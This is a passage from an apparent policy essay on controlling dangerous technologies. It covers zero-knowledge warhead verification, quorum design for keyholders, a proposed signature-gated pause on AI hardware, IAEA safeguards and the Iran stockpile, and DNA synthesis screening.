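Arms inspection is an especially difficult case of sharing one fact without revealing others. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors have to know that the warheads are real, because the country could otherwise dismantle dummies and keep the weapons. But no country wants a rival to learn how its warheads work. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) ask whether a country can convince inspectors that an object is a nuclear weapon without revealing anything else.

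The traditional answer is an information barrier, usually an electronic system that takes secret measurements and displays only a pass or a fail. Neither side can fully trust it, since the host might have rigged the display and the inspector might have bugged the electronics. *A zero knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a system that never measures the secret. The system adapts the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything more.

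The inspector first chooses a reference warhead, perhaps from a missile on active duty, since that is likely to carry a real one. The method then compares other warheads with it by firing neutrons through them at a set of detectors. On its own, the pattern of neutrons that came through would reveal the design, much as an X-ray would. So the host, out of the inspector's sight, loads each detector with the opposite of the expected pattern before the inspection.

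Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,200 counts at each detector. Where the real warhead would add 700 counts, the host loads 500 beforehand, and where it would add 300, the host loads 900. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to 1,200, give or take random noise of about 35. The inspector would see the same result if there were no warhead, so she learns nothing about the design. If a fake adds 800 counts in the first position instead of 700, the total there is 1,300, which exceeds the agreed total by nearly three times the noise.

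A dishonest host could try loading the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns the sets of detectors to the objects, including the reference warhead. With one reference and one fake, a host who has prepared one set of detectors for each has an even chance of passing a single round. If every mismatch shows up, the chance of passing ten rounds with fresh detectors is less than one in a thousand. A mismatch also leaves a pattern on the detectors, so a host who cheats risks revealing the design.

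In 2016 a team at Princeton and its plasma physics laboratory tested the method on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel. Their seven detectors contained tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when fast neutrons hit them, so there were no electronics to tamper with. The team arranged the cubes in five ways and tested each arrangement ten times. When the arrangement matched the reference, the result looked like pure noise. When they swapped the cubes from left to right, added a steel cube or removed one, the result was unmistakably different.

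The hardest substitution to detect was a single aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine object would produce a difference that large about 1.3 per cent of the time, so inspectors would want to repeat the test before accusing anyone. The team used only one viewing angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material.

Princeton University (2016) lists several questions that the experiment left open. Inspectors need a way to obtain a reference warhead and confirm that it is real, both sides have to trust the loaded detectors, and somebody has to show that the method is safe to use on actual weapons. The first is probably the most serious, because if the reference were a dummy, any matching dummy would pass the test. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, 2016) presents another method, which uses both an object's shape and its mixture of isotopes, and hides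 the details by physically scrambling them in a way that is very hard to reverse. Neither method can find an undeclared warhead, but both could make a country more willing to let inspectors examine the ones it declares.

### Three keys out of five

A bank can fit a safe-deposit box with several locks and give the keys to different people. A control system could work the same way, with keys held by, say, a court, a parliamentary committee and several foreign governments. The number of keyholders who must agree is called the quorum.

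Suppose that there are five keyholders, three must agree, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of helping somebody to abuse the system. The chance that at least three do so is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 per cent. A single keyholder in sole charge would have a 10 per cent chance of abuse. But keyholders can also make the opposite mistake. If each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly refusing when the system is really needed, the chance that three or more refuse, and so block it, is 5.8 per cent.

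| Keys needed, out of five | Chance of abuse | Chance of blocking a needed action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

In the last row, every keyholder has a veto, like the five states in the earlier Security Council example. Three keys look like a good compromise with these invented numbers. Four might be better for a surveillance system that could support a dictatorship, and two might be enough for a short pause in a laboratory's work.

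These figures assume that the keyholders make their mistakes independently, which is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose each still has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, but half of this comes from a common cause, such as a forged intelligence report that deceives all five. The chance of abuse when three keys are required then rises from 0.9 to 5.1 per cent. If all the risk comes from common causes, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as with one keyholder. Correlation also makes needed actions more likely to be blocked. If half of each keyholder's 20 per cent chance of wrongly refusing comes from a common cause, the chance of a block rises from 5.8 to 11 per cent.

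Five officials appointed by the same president and reading the same briefings therefore provide much less protection than five independent officials would. Keyholders from rival countries would be more independent, but they may also have more reason to refuse. A government might refuse far more than 20 per cent of the time if it expects a pause to hurt its own companies most.

### A pause that needs weekly signatures

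Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. In his most detailed version, manufacturers would put a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which had no connection with the military.

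The signatures would be the same for every device, so the three bodies could not keep one company's devices running without keeping everyone's running. This is meant to stop governments from exempting their own armed forces, which he thinks would happen if the pause relied on law alone. It also distinguishes his plan from export controls, under which a country trusts its own side and restricts the other. He leaves out consumer computers to avoid putting kill switches in laptops or coercing small countries, and he expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to those computers. Whether manufacturers can make such chips secure is a separate question.

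Buterin argues that the scheme would do little harm to developers until someone used it. This is less certain because the hardware stops unless all three bodies agree to keep it running, so any one of them could halt industrial AI everywhere. In the earlier example, the system stayed off until enough keyholders agreed to use it. If each body has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly withholding its signature, the chance of an unjustified halt is 27 per cent. But if each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly signing when the world needs a halt, the chance that all three sign is 0.8 per cent.

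So the design is very good at stopping AI but poor at preventing needless stops. If the hardware needed only two of the three signatures, the chance of an unjustified halt would fall to 2.8 per cent, but the chance of missing a necessary halt would rise to about 10 per cent. A body might also fail to sign because of a cyberattack or a budget dispute, and hospitals that relied on the same hardware would lose it too.

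Weekly signing also delays any shutdown. If a danger appeared an hour after the signatures went out, the hardware would run for almost another week. That might be fine for a problem that develops over months, but it is far too slow for the cases Bostrom worries about most, where control has to work within hours. Daily signatures would shorten the delay, but they would also give the bodies seven times as many chances to fail.

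### Who could remove the limits

Legislators can repeal a legal limit on their own power. Ackerman thinks the United States would never adopt his design as a constitutional amendment, so he suggests putting much of it into an ordinary statute. A later Congress could then repeal the 80 per cent rule by a simple majority, most likely when the rule was about to end an emergency.

A constitution is harder to change, and some forbid any amendment during an emergency. Albert and Roznai, in *Emergency Unamendability*, ask whether such a ban is wise. It would stop a popular leader from exploiting a crisis, and they point out that George W. Bush's approval rating reached 90 per cent after the September 11 attacks. But it would also stop legislators from repairing a constitution that couldn't cope with the danger. This drawback matters a great deal for technologies nobody has invented yet, because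 the people who write the rules can't know which powers will be needed.

A leader might also ignore the limit. If a president keeps his emergency powers after losing the vote, Ackerman relies on judges to declare the emergency over and start hearing prisoners' cases. The breach would at least be easy to understand, for example if the president got 75 votes when he needed 80. Officials throughout the country would have to choose between the president and the law, and Ackerman admits that he can't say what the public would do.

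Technical limits take longer to remove than legal ones. A parliament can repeal a law in a day, but a government that wanted AI hardware without Buterin's chip would have to replace or modify a huge number of machines. The delay gives opponents time to organise. The chip doesn't help if the government never installed it in its military computers, and a state that makes its own hardware could leave it out. Outsiders can also get past technical limits, as intruders have done with systems that telephone companies built for police wiretaps.

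### Limits that block a justified use

The quorum table shows that each extra key makes abuse less likely but also makes the system more likely to fail when people need it. Better keyholders would help with both problems, as would faster and more reliable evidence. If neither is available, the system's designers have to decide whether abuse or failure would be worse.

Combining Ackerman's ladder with a quorum would reduce the conflict. Two of the five keyholders might be able to order a three-day stop, while a month-long stop would need three and anything longer would need four. With the numbers above, the first step would fail only 0.7 per cent of the time when it was needed. There would be an 8.1 per cent chance of abuse, but it would last only three days. A stop of more than a month would be very hard to abuse, and the keyholders would have had a month to study the evidence before deciding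 on it, so they should make fewer mistakes than the table assumes.

Two keyholders could try to get round this by ordering one short stop after another. Ackerman's design for emergency powers guards against the same tactic. A government that lost a vote at the 80 per cent stage would need 80 per cent to declare a new emergency straight afterwards, and the requirement would fall only gradually over the following months. The same rule would work for the keyholders.

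This arrangement suits controls whose effects are easy to reverse. A company can restart a paused training run and claim compensation for the lost days. The arrangement suits surveillance much less well, because someone who gained access to everybody's private recordings for three days could keep copies forever.

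## Limiting spread and detecting breaches: nuclear technology

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were four at the time. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa secretly built six bombs and later dismantled them. Governments have kept the number of nuclear powers well below what Kennedy feared, without creating the international monopoly that Acheson and Lilienthal wanted.

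### Why a bomb is hard to make in secret

A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither occurs naturally in useful amounts. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapon designers want around 90 per cent. Separating it is slow because the isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by about 1 per cent. During the Second World War the United States enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in a building about half a mile long. Producing plutonium requires a reactor and a plant where operators dissolve the intensely radioactive fuel behind thick shielding.

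Work on this scale takes money, specialists and years, and satellites can often spot the construction, so inspectors have only a limited number of sites to watch.

Many people credit the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, with the fact that so few countries have tried to get the bomb. Under the treaty, the five states that had exploded a device before 1967 keep their weapons and promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire any and lets inspectors check, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. No country has carried out its first nuclear test while it was a member. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test.

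Countries that didn't want a bomb had little reason not to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its many compliant members are weaker evidence that it works than they seem. American alliances may have mattered as much. South Korea dropped a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s under American pressure, and the United States made Taiwan close down its weapons work in 1988 after a defector revealed it. Yet Britain and France built bombs as NATO members, and Sweden gave up its programme without belonging to any alliance. Cost explains even less, since Pakistan and North Korea built bombs while poor.

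Most governments never tried to build nuclear weapons. If lack of interest is the main reason, the nuclear record makes controls look more effective than they were, and it is a weak guide to any technology that nearly everybody wants. Lack of interest and outside controls probably reinforce each other, because inspectors and a worried ally can more easily dissuade a government that is only mildly tempted.

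### How inspectors follow the material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the checks, which it calls safeguards. A state with a comprehensive agreement must declare all its nuclear material in peaceful use and hand over the designs of its plants. Inspectors then walk through each plant to check it against the drawings. Under the original rules, a state normally had to send the design of a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The revised rule requires the state to send design information as soon as it decides to build.

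The operator then balances its accounts for each period by adding the nuclear material that came in to the opening stock, then subtracting what went out and what remains. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because uranium sticks in pipes and instruments are imprecise, so inspectors take their own measurements to check whether honest error could explain it.

At a large plant, measurement error can be big enough to hide diverted plutonium. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the amount the IAEA assumes a bomb might need.

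Seals and cameras help fill this gap and cover the time between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, an inspector doesn't have to measure the contents again. She still has to expect tricks, and the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists several, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another plant for an inspection.

These measures mainly check what the state has declared. To look for undeclared activity, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories. The laboratories can find single particles of uranium and measure their enrichment, so it is very hard to clean a plant well enough to hide the evidence.

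A state that accepts the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997, must report on its uranium mines, which ordinary safeguards leave out, and on activities such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also make short-notice visits to places where the state has declared no nuclear material. According to the IAEA, 136 states had a protocol in force a few years ago. The agency will conclude that *all* of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the country has a protocol in force.

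Some countries accept much more limited safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that safeguards cover only particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear powers.

### How much material, and how quickly

Inspectors can't look for every gram, so the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount somebody might be able to make a bomb from, allowing for losses in manufacture. "Conversion time" is the time needed to turn the material into finished metal parts. The last column below shows the "timeliness goal", which is how soon the agency has traditionally aimed to detect a diversion.

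| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as a pure compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

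The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else, and they exclude the time to assemble the bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. By that standard, the one-month detection time in the first row is still too long for metal that could become bomb parts in ten days.

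More frequent visits would add to the safeguards budget, which is roughly €160 million a year. In Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026), the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. They therefore spent about ten days at each on average. A good chokepoint makes monitoring much cheaper. The whole safeguards system costs about two cents per person on earth, whereas Bostrom priced his High-tech Panopticon at $140 per person.

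### What the system caught and what it missed

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited the buildings it had declared at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre, near Baghdad. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, inspectors with much greater powers found a huge secret enrichment programme, part of it on the same site. The programme relied mainly on giant magnets, a method the Americans had abandoned as inefficient after the Second World War, so hardly anybody was looking for it.

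Iraq had also begun rushing to make one bomb from the enriched fuel of its research reactors. That fuel was under safeguards, but inspectors came only about every six months, and the war probably stopped the plan before they could have noticed it.

Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) date the most significant changes in safeguards to the years after 1991. Inspectors, who had mostly checked whether a state's declaration was correct, began to check whether it was also complete. This change led to environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol.

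North Korea was an early test of the new approach, and the inspectors did well. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples showed that it had done so more than once. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 North Korea answered by announcing that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal, and a deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and, in October 2006, tested a bomb, fourteen years after other governments learned of the breach.

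Safeguards almost entirely failed to detect the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using workshops and middlemen in several countries. Records of nuclear material couldn't reveal this trade, because the goods were drawings, motors and metal tubes. Supplier countries had lists of exports that required safeguards, but Khan's customers could buy many parts through front companies or from places with weak controls.

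American and British intelligence services exposed the network. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later.

South Africa is the best evidence that inspectors can confirm disarmament after the event. It dismantled its bombs before joining the NPT in 1991 and admitted only in 1993 that it had had them. The government wanted to be believed, and it helped inspectors work through years of operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the country had produced. The inspectors compared this estimate with what was left and found no sign that any was missing.

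### Smaller plants

Oak Ridge enriched uranium by diffusion, which forces a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in units of separative work, and the formula shows how much easier centrifuges are to hide:

work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)].

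P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their fractions of uranium-235. One significant quantity is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Making it from natural uranium, with 0.3 per cent uranium-235 left in the waste, takes about 5,400 separative work units. A diffusion plant uses roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit, for a total of more than 13 million. A modern centrifuge plant uses about 50 per unit, for a total of 270,000, as much as a hundred British homes use in a year.

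A centrifuge hall can fit inside a warehouse or under a mountain, and its owner can quickly switch it to making weapons-grade uranium. A plant that supplies one large power reactor does around 110,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, enough to enrich the uranium for about twenty bombs. A bomb-maker still needs uranium but no longer needs a large, conspicuous building to enrich it, so suppliers and intelligence agencies have to watch the trade in special steels, carbon fibre and precision machine tools, all of which have many innocent uses.

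Laser enrichment could weaken the chokepoint further. A laser tuned to the right wavelength acts mainly on atoms or molecules containing uranium-235, so a plant might need fewer stages and less space. In 2000 South Korean scientists used lasers to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, and their government did not tell the IAEA until 2004. Suitable lasers are hard to build, and companies have struggled for decades to make the method profitable, which gives some protection. Commercial success would weaken that protection, because more people would learn the method and a market for the parts would develop.

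### The Iran deal as an option

In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors then found particles of highly enriched uranium in swipe samples, and Iran admitted that it had bought centrifuge technology abroad. After more than a decade of disputes and sanctions, Iran reached a deal with six powers and the European Union in July 2015.

Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched gas, and cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It also accepted the Additional Protocol and continuous monitoring of its centrifuge workshops. American officials estimated that its breakout time, the time needed to make enough material for one bomb, would rise from two or three months to about a year. That would give the other parties about a year to respond. In 2025 this extra monitoring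 cost only €10.4 million a year, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

The powers also kept the option of restoring UN sanctions through a clause known as snapback. If any party complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia could normally veto sanctions, but it couldn't block their return, because Britain, France or the United States could veto the resolution to keep them lifted.

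The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still confirming that Iran was keeping its main commitments. A year later Iran began to abandon the deal's limits step by step. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency can no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made.

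The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025. The same day, Iran told the agency that it planned a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran on the day of the planned visit. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June, the agency withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. A year later, the inspectors still didn't know exactly where the new plant was.

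Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the clause expired, and the sanctions returned a month later. The mechanism worked as its designers intended, but the episode also shows the risk of giving such an option a fixed end date. The three countries had to trigger snapback before the deadline or lose the ability to do so, and once they had triggered it, they had nothing similar left to offer or withhold.

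The drafters of snapback protected the sanctions from a veto but not the means of enforcing them, so Russia and China could still obstruct enforcement. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that this obstruction paralysed the committee meant to supervise the sanctions. *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries vetoed an American-backed resolution on monitoring the sanctions.

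### A stockpile nobody can find

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the agency's last estimate of Iran's stock of enriched uranium gas, as of the day the bombing began. The last two columns are simple arithmetic. Their figures are upper limits because the IAEA says only that each batch was enriched "up to" the stated level.

| Enriched up to | Uranium | Uranium-235 | Significant quantities |
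|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 0.5–1.5 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |

The second row has a range because 20 per cent is the boundary between two of the IAEA's categories. The first row, which matters most, amounts to about ten weapons' worth. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* gives the same figure. In solid form the material would take up about 130 litres, less than a bathtub, though Iran would have to keep it in separate containers to prevent an accidental chain reaction.

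Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is also very close to weapon grade. By the formula above, raising one bomb's worth from 60 to 90 per cent takes about 60 to 85 units of work, compared with 5,400 when starting from natural uranium. If Iran had a hidden group of 170 advanced centrifuges, each doing about five units a year, it could do this in four or five weeks. Nobody has shown that such a group exists, but inspectors can't rule it out because they have had no access to the centrifuge workshops since February 2021.

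The strikes set back the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, which had held more than 20,000 centrifuges. Davar's *יו"ר סבא"א*, an Israeli news report, quotes Grossi as saying in October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no repair work at the damaged sites since June 2025. But Dawn reports that the agency and Western governments believe most of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent survived. In February 2026 satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored it. Iran refused when inspectors asked to look inside.

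Later that month the United States and Israel attacked again. By June the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a Washington research group, described a near-total loss of monitoring. Inspectors could still visit the power station at Bushehr, but before June 2025 they had carried out near-daily inspections in Iran, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

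On 13 November 2026 Grossi reported that the agency could not confirm that Iran had diverted no material, because inspectors had gone seventeen months without checking material they usually aim to check every month. This doesn't mean that Iran has diverted any. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* says he proposed a gradual return of inspectors to build confidence for a wider agreement.

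The attacks damaged Iran's centrifuges, but inspectors can no longer measure its uranium stock. If Iran has no hidden centrifuges, the attacks may have delayed a weapon by years. If it has a few hundred, the world has less warning of a weapon than it had when inspectors were weighing the stock.

### Fuel without the factory

Iran has always said that it enriches uranium for peaceful purposes, and the NPT recognises a right to civilian nuclear energy. Several governments have therefore tried to make national enrichment plants unnecessary, without taking over the whole industry.

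Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco under a 1970 treaty, and each government can veto a transfer of the technology. Urenco supplies centrifuges through a company it now shares with the French firm Orano. The machines come as sealed "black boxes", so plants in France and the United States can operate them without the host country learning how to make them. A host that threw out its partners would keep the machines it had, but would struggle to repair them or build more. A single insider can still steal the technology, as Khan did while working for a subcontractor, and his theft gave Pakistan its start in enrichment.

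The IAEA's own fuel bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2017 and holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to run a large reactor for three years. A state can buy from it if political trouble cuts off its normal supply and its safeguards record is in order, but no state has yet needed to.

The fuel bank is meant for countries that worry about depending on foreign suppliers, as Iran has reason to. In the 1970s the Shah bought a stake in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, but after the 1979 revolution Iran never received the enriched uranium it expected. A fuel bank would have resolved that complaint, but a government that wants enrichment for prestige or to keep the option of building a bomb would still want it. The United Arab Emirates seems to have had neither motive, and in 2009 it agreed to do without enrichment and buy its fuel abroad.

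Neighbouring states can also monitor each other. Argentina and Brazil once ran rival enrichment programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they now inspect each other's facilities through a joint agency described by Hiroshima for Peace. Each has a stronger interest in detecting cheating by the other than an International Atomic Energy Agency inspector does.

### Finding a breach and acting on it

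Detection of breaches has usually been better than the response. Inspectors failed badly in Iraq, and they missed several secret programmes that intelligence services or exiles found. But they caught North Korea's breach early, and in Iran they measured the growing stock of enriched uranium almost to the kilogram until the attacks began. It is hard to find a known case of a state secretly taking a bomb's worth of material from a plant under full inspection.

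A breach then goes to the IAEA's board, which can report it to the Security Council. After such a report in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop enrichment and then imposed sanctions. In 2026 the board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China oppose it. When the Council met on the subject on 27 October, both countries voted against putting it on the agenda.

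Governments can use an estimate of breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb, to judge how long they have to respond, but they may not agree on a response in that time. North Korea's neighbours had years of warning, but they feared a war that could have destroyed Seoul, and more evidence would not have made military action any safer. They chose negotiation and sanctions, neither of which stopped North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

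Force is faster, but it can destroy the means of detection. The Business Times notes that military action against Iran followed IAEA findings twice within eighteen months. A state that expects inspections to lead to bombing has a reason to keep inspectors out, and may fear that their records will help an attacker choose targets. In Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, blamed the attacks for the IAEA's loss of knowledge and said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect.

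He is partly right. Near-daily inspections ended when the bombing started, but Iran had withdrawn from the wider monitoring four years earlier and has also kept inspectors away from most of the unbombed sites. According to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026), Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, was still refusing on 29 November to accept inspection demands from an agency that would not condemn the attacks.

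## Limiting spread and detecting breaches: biology and chemistry

Nuclear inspectors track plutonium by measuring it, but that doesn't work for bacteria because they multiply. In good conditions, a bacterium that divides every half hour could have more than 280 trillion descendants after a day. Somebody could take a trace from a freezer and grow more elsewhere without changing the recorded stock. Biology therefore has no equivalent of the "significant quantity" that IAEA inspectors look for.

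A laboratory that grows dangerous pathogens can fit into a few rooms, unlike the huge uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, and much of its equipment is also useful for making vaccines or beer. Scientists have published the genomes of smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that unlicensed American laboratories have operated until someone found them by accident.

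Chemical weapons are somewhere in between. Chemicals don't reproduce, and an army needs tonnes of them, so inspectors can weigh a stockpile. But many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. For example, water utilities purify drinking water with chlorine, which Syrian forces dropped on towns.

Making a biological or chemical weapon takes practical skill as well as published knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo in 1993, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Two years later it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the city's underground. The scarcity of practical skill has so far protected the world at least as much as any law has, and many biosecurity specialists worry that AI will make that skill more common.

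### The chokepoints that remain

Governments can still restrict access to the most dangerous pathogens. An American laboratory that holds a pathogen on the official list of "select agents" must register, and its staff must pass an FBI check. These rules don't stop an insider. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist with authorised access. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

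Equipment is a weaker chokepoint. More than forty governments coordinate export licences for items such as large fermenters through an informal body called the Australia Group. They can delay a suspicious buyer, but they can't block all sales, because vaccine factories need the same equipment. Countries outside the group also make similar machines.

Synthetic DNA looks more promising. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from the Institute for Progress, reports an assessment of more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets. The assessment found none as good, because a DNA order shows both who the customer is and what they want to make. About 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and some 70 per cent of them are in the United States, China and the European Union.

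Controls on DNA synthesis are still much easier to get around than controls on uranium. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch (quoted in Chinese in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

### How DNA synthesis screening works

A company that screens its orders uses software to compare each sequence with known pathogens and toxins. A match is called a "sequence of concern". *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent standards share two levels of customer checks. Every customer must prove their identity, and anyone who orders a sequence of concern must also show that they and their project are legitimate. The company keeps records so that investigators can connect orders or trace material after an incident. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance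 from the American health department, recommends that customers also keep records when they pass such material on.

Checking customers is the expensive part of screening. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18, with similar or better accuracy. Even at the lower price, a company that screens has a cost that its competitors can avoid. Jason Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning customers away, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale. Companies like his are asking for regulation for this reason.

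### How much of the industry screens, and how well

The share of the industry that screens depends on whether one measures market share or counts companies. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who screen voluntarily, have about 80 per cent of the world market, according to NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers, about 10 per cent, have publicly identifiable screening. Both figures can be right, because the consortium includes many of the largest companies, and others may screen without advertising it. The count of companies matters more for security, since someone with bad intentions can choose a small supplier.

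IFP argues that screening can work without covering every supplier. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. In IFP's model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent of suppliers achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60 per cent. IFP's target for 2030 is for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

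If 80 per cent of companies screened orders and their checks worked 90 per cent of the time, a dangerous order sent to a random company would have a 72 per cent chance of being caught. That would deter many people. But if each of Bostrom's eight thousand undeterrable people placed one order, more than two thousand orders would still go through. Most of the buyers would lack the skill to do anything terrible with the DNA. Screening adds to the protection that this lack of skill provides, but can't replace it.

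The LoJack comparison also has a weak point. Honest buyers need to know which suppliers meet the rules, but any list of compliant suppliers also reveals which suppliers don't comply.

Independent tests suggest that current screening is much worse than the target. Zakaria and colleagues describe one in which testers ordered genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus for a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. IFP acknowledges that experts argued fiercely about the method, but says that several unpublished studies involving industry and governments also found screening inadequate.

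In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some protein sequences redesigned by AI had escaped detection in computer tests of screening software. They had not shown that the designs would be dangerous, and Hindustan Times reports that the screening companies had issued fixes before the paper appeared. According to Zakaria and colleagues, later tests of the updated software still found large differences between products.

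### The rules in late 2026

Screening was voluntary for most of this period. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) begins its history of screening with demonstrations such as the purchase of a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier in 2006. The US government issued its first voluntary guidance in 2010 and made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024. The Trump administration then ordered a replacement, which arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

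| Rule | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy, 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must buy from certified suppliers | In force by stages until October 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Every supplier selling to American customers | Before Congress |
| UK guidance, 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published |
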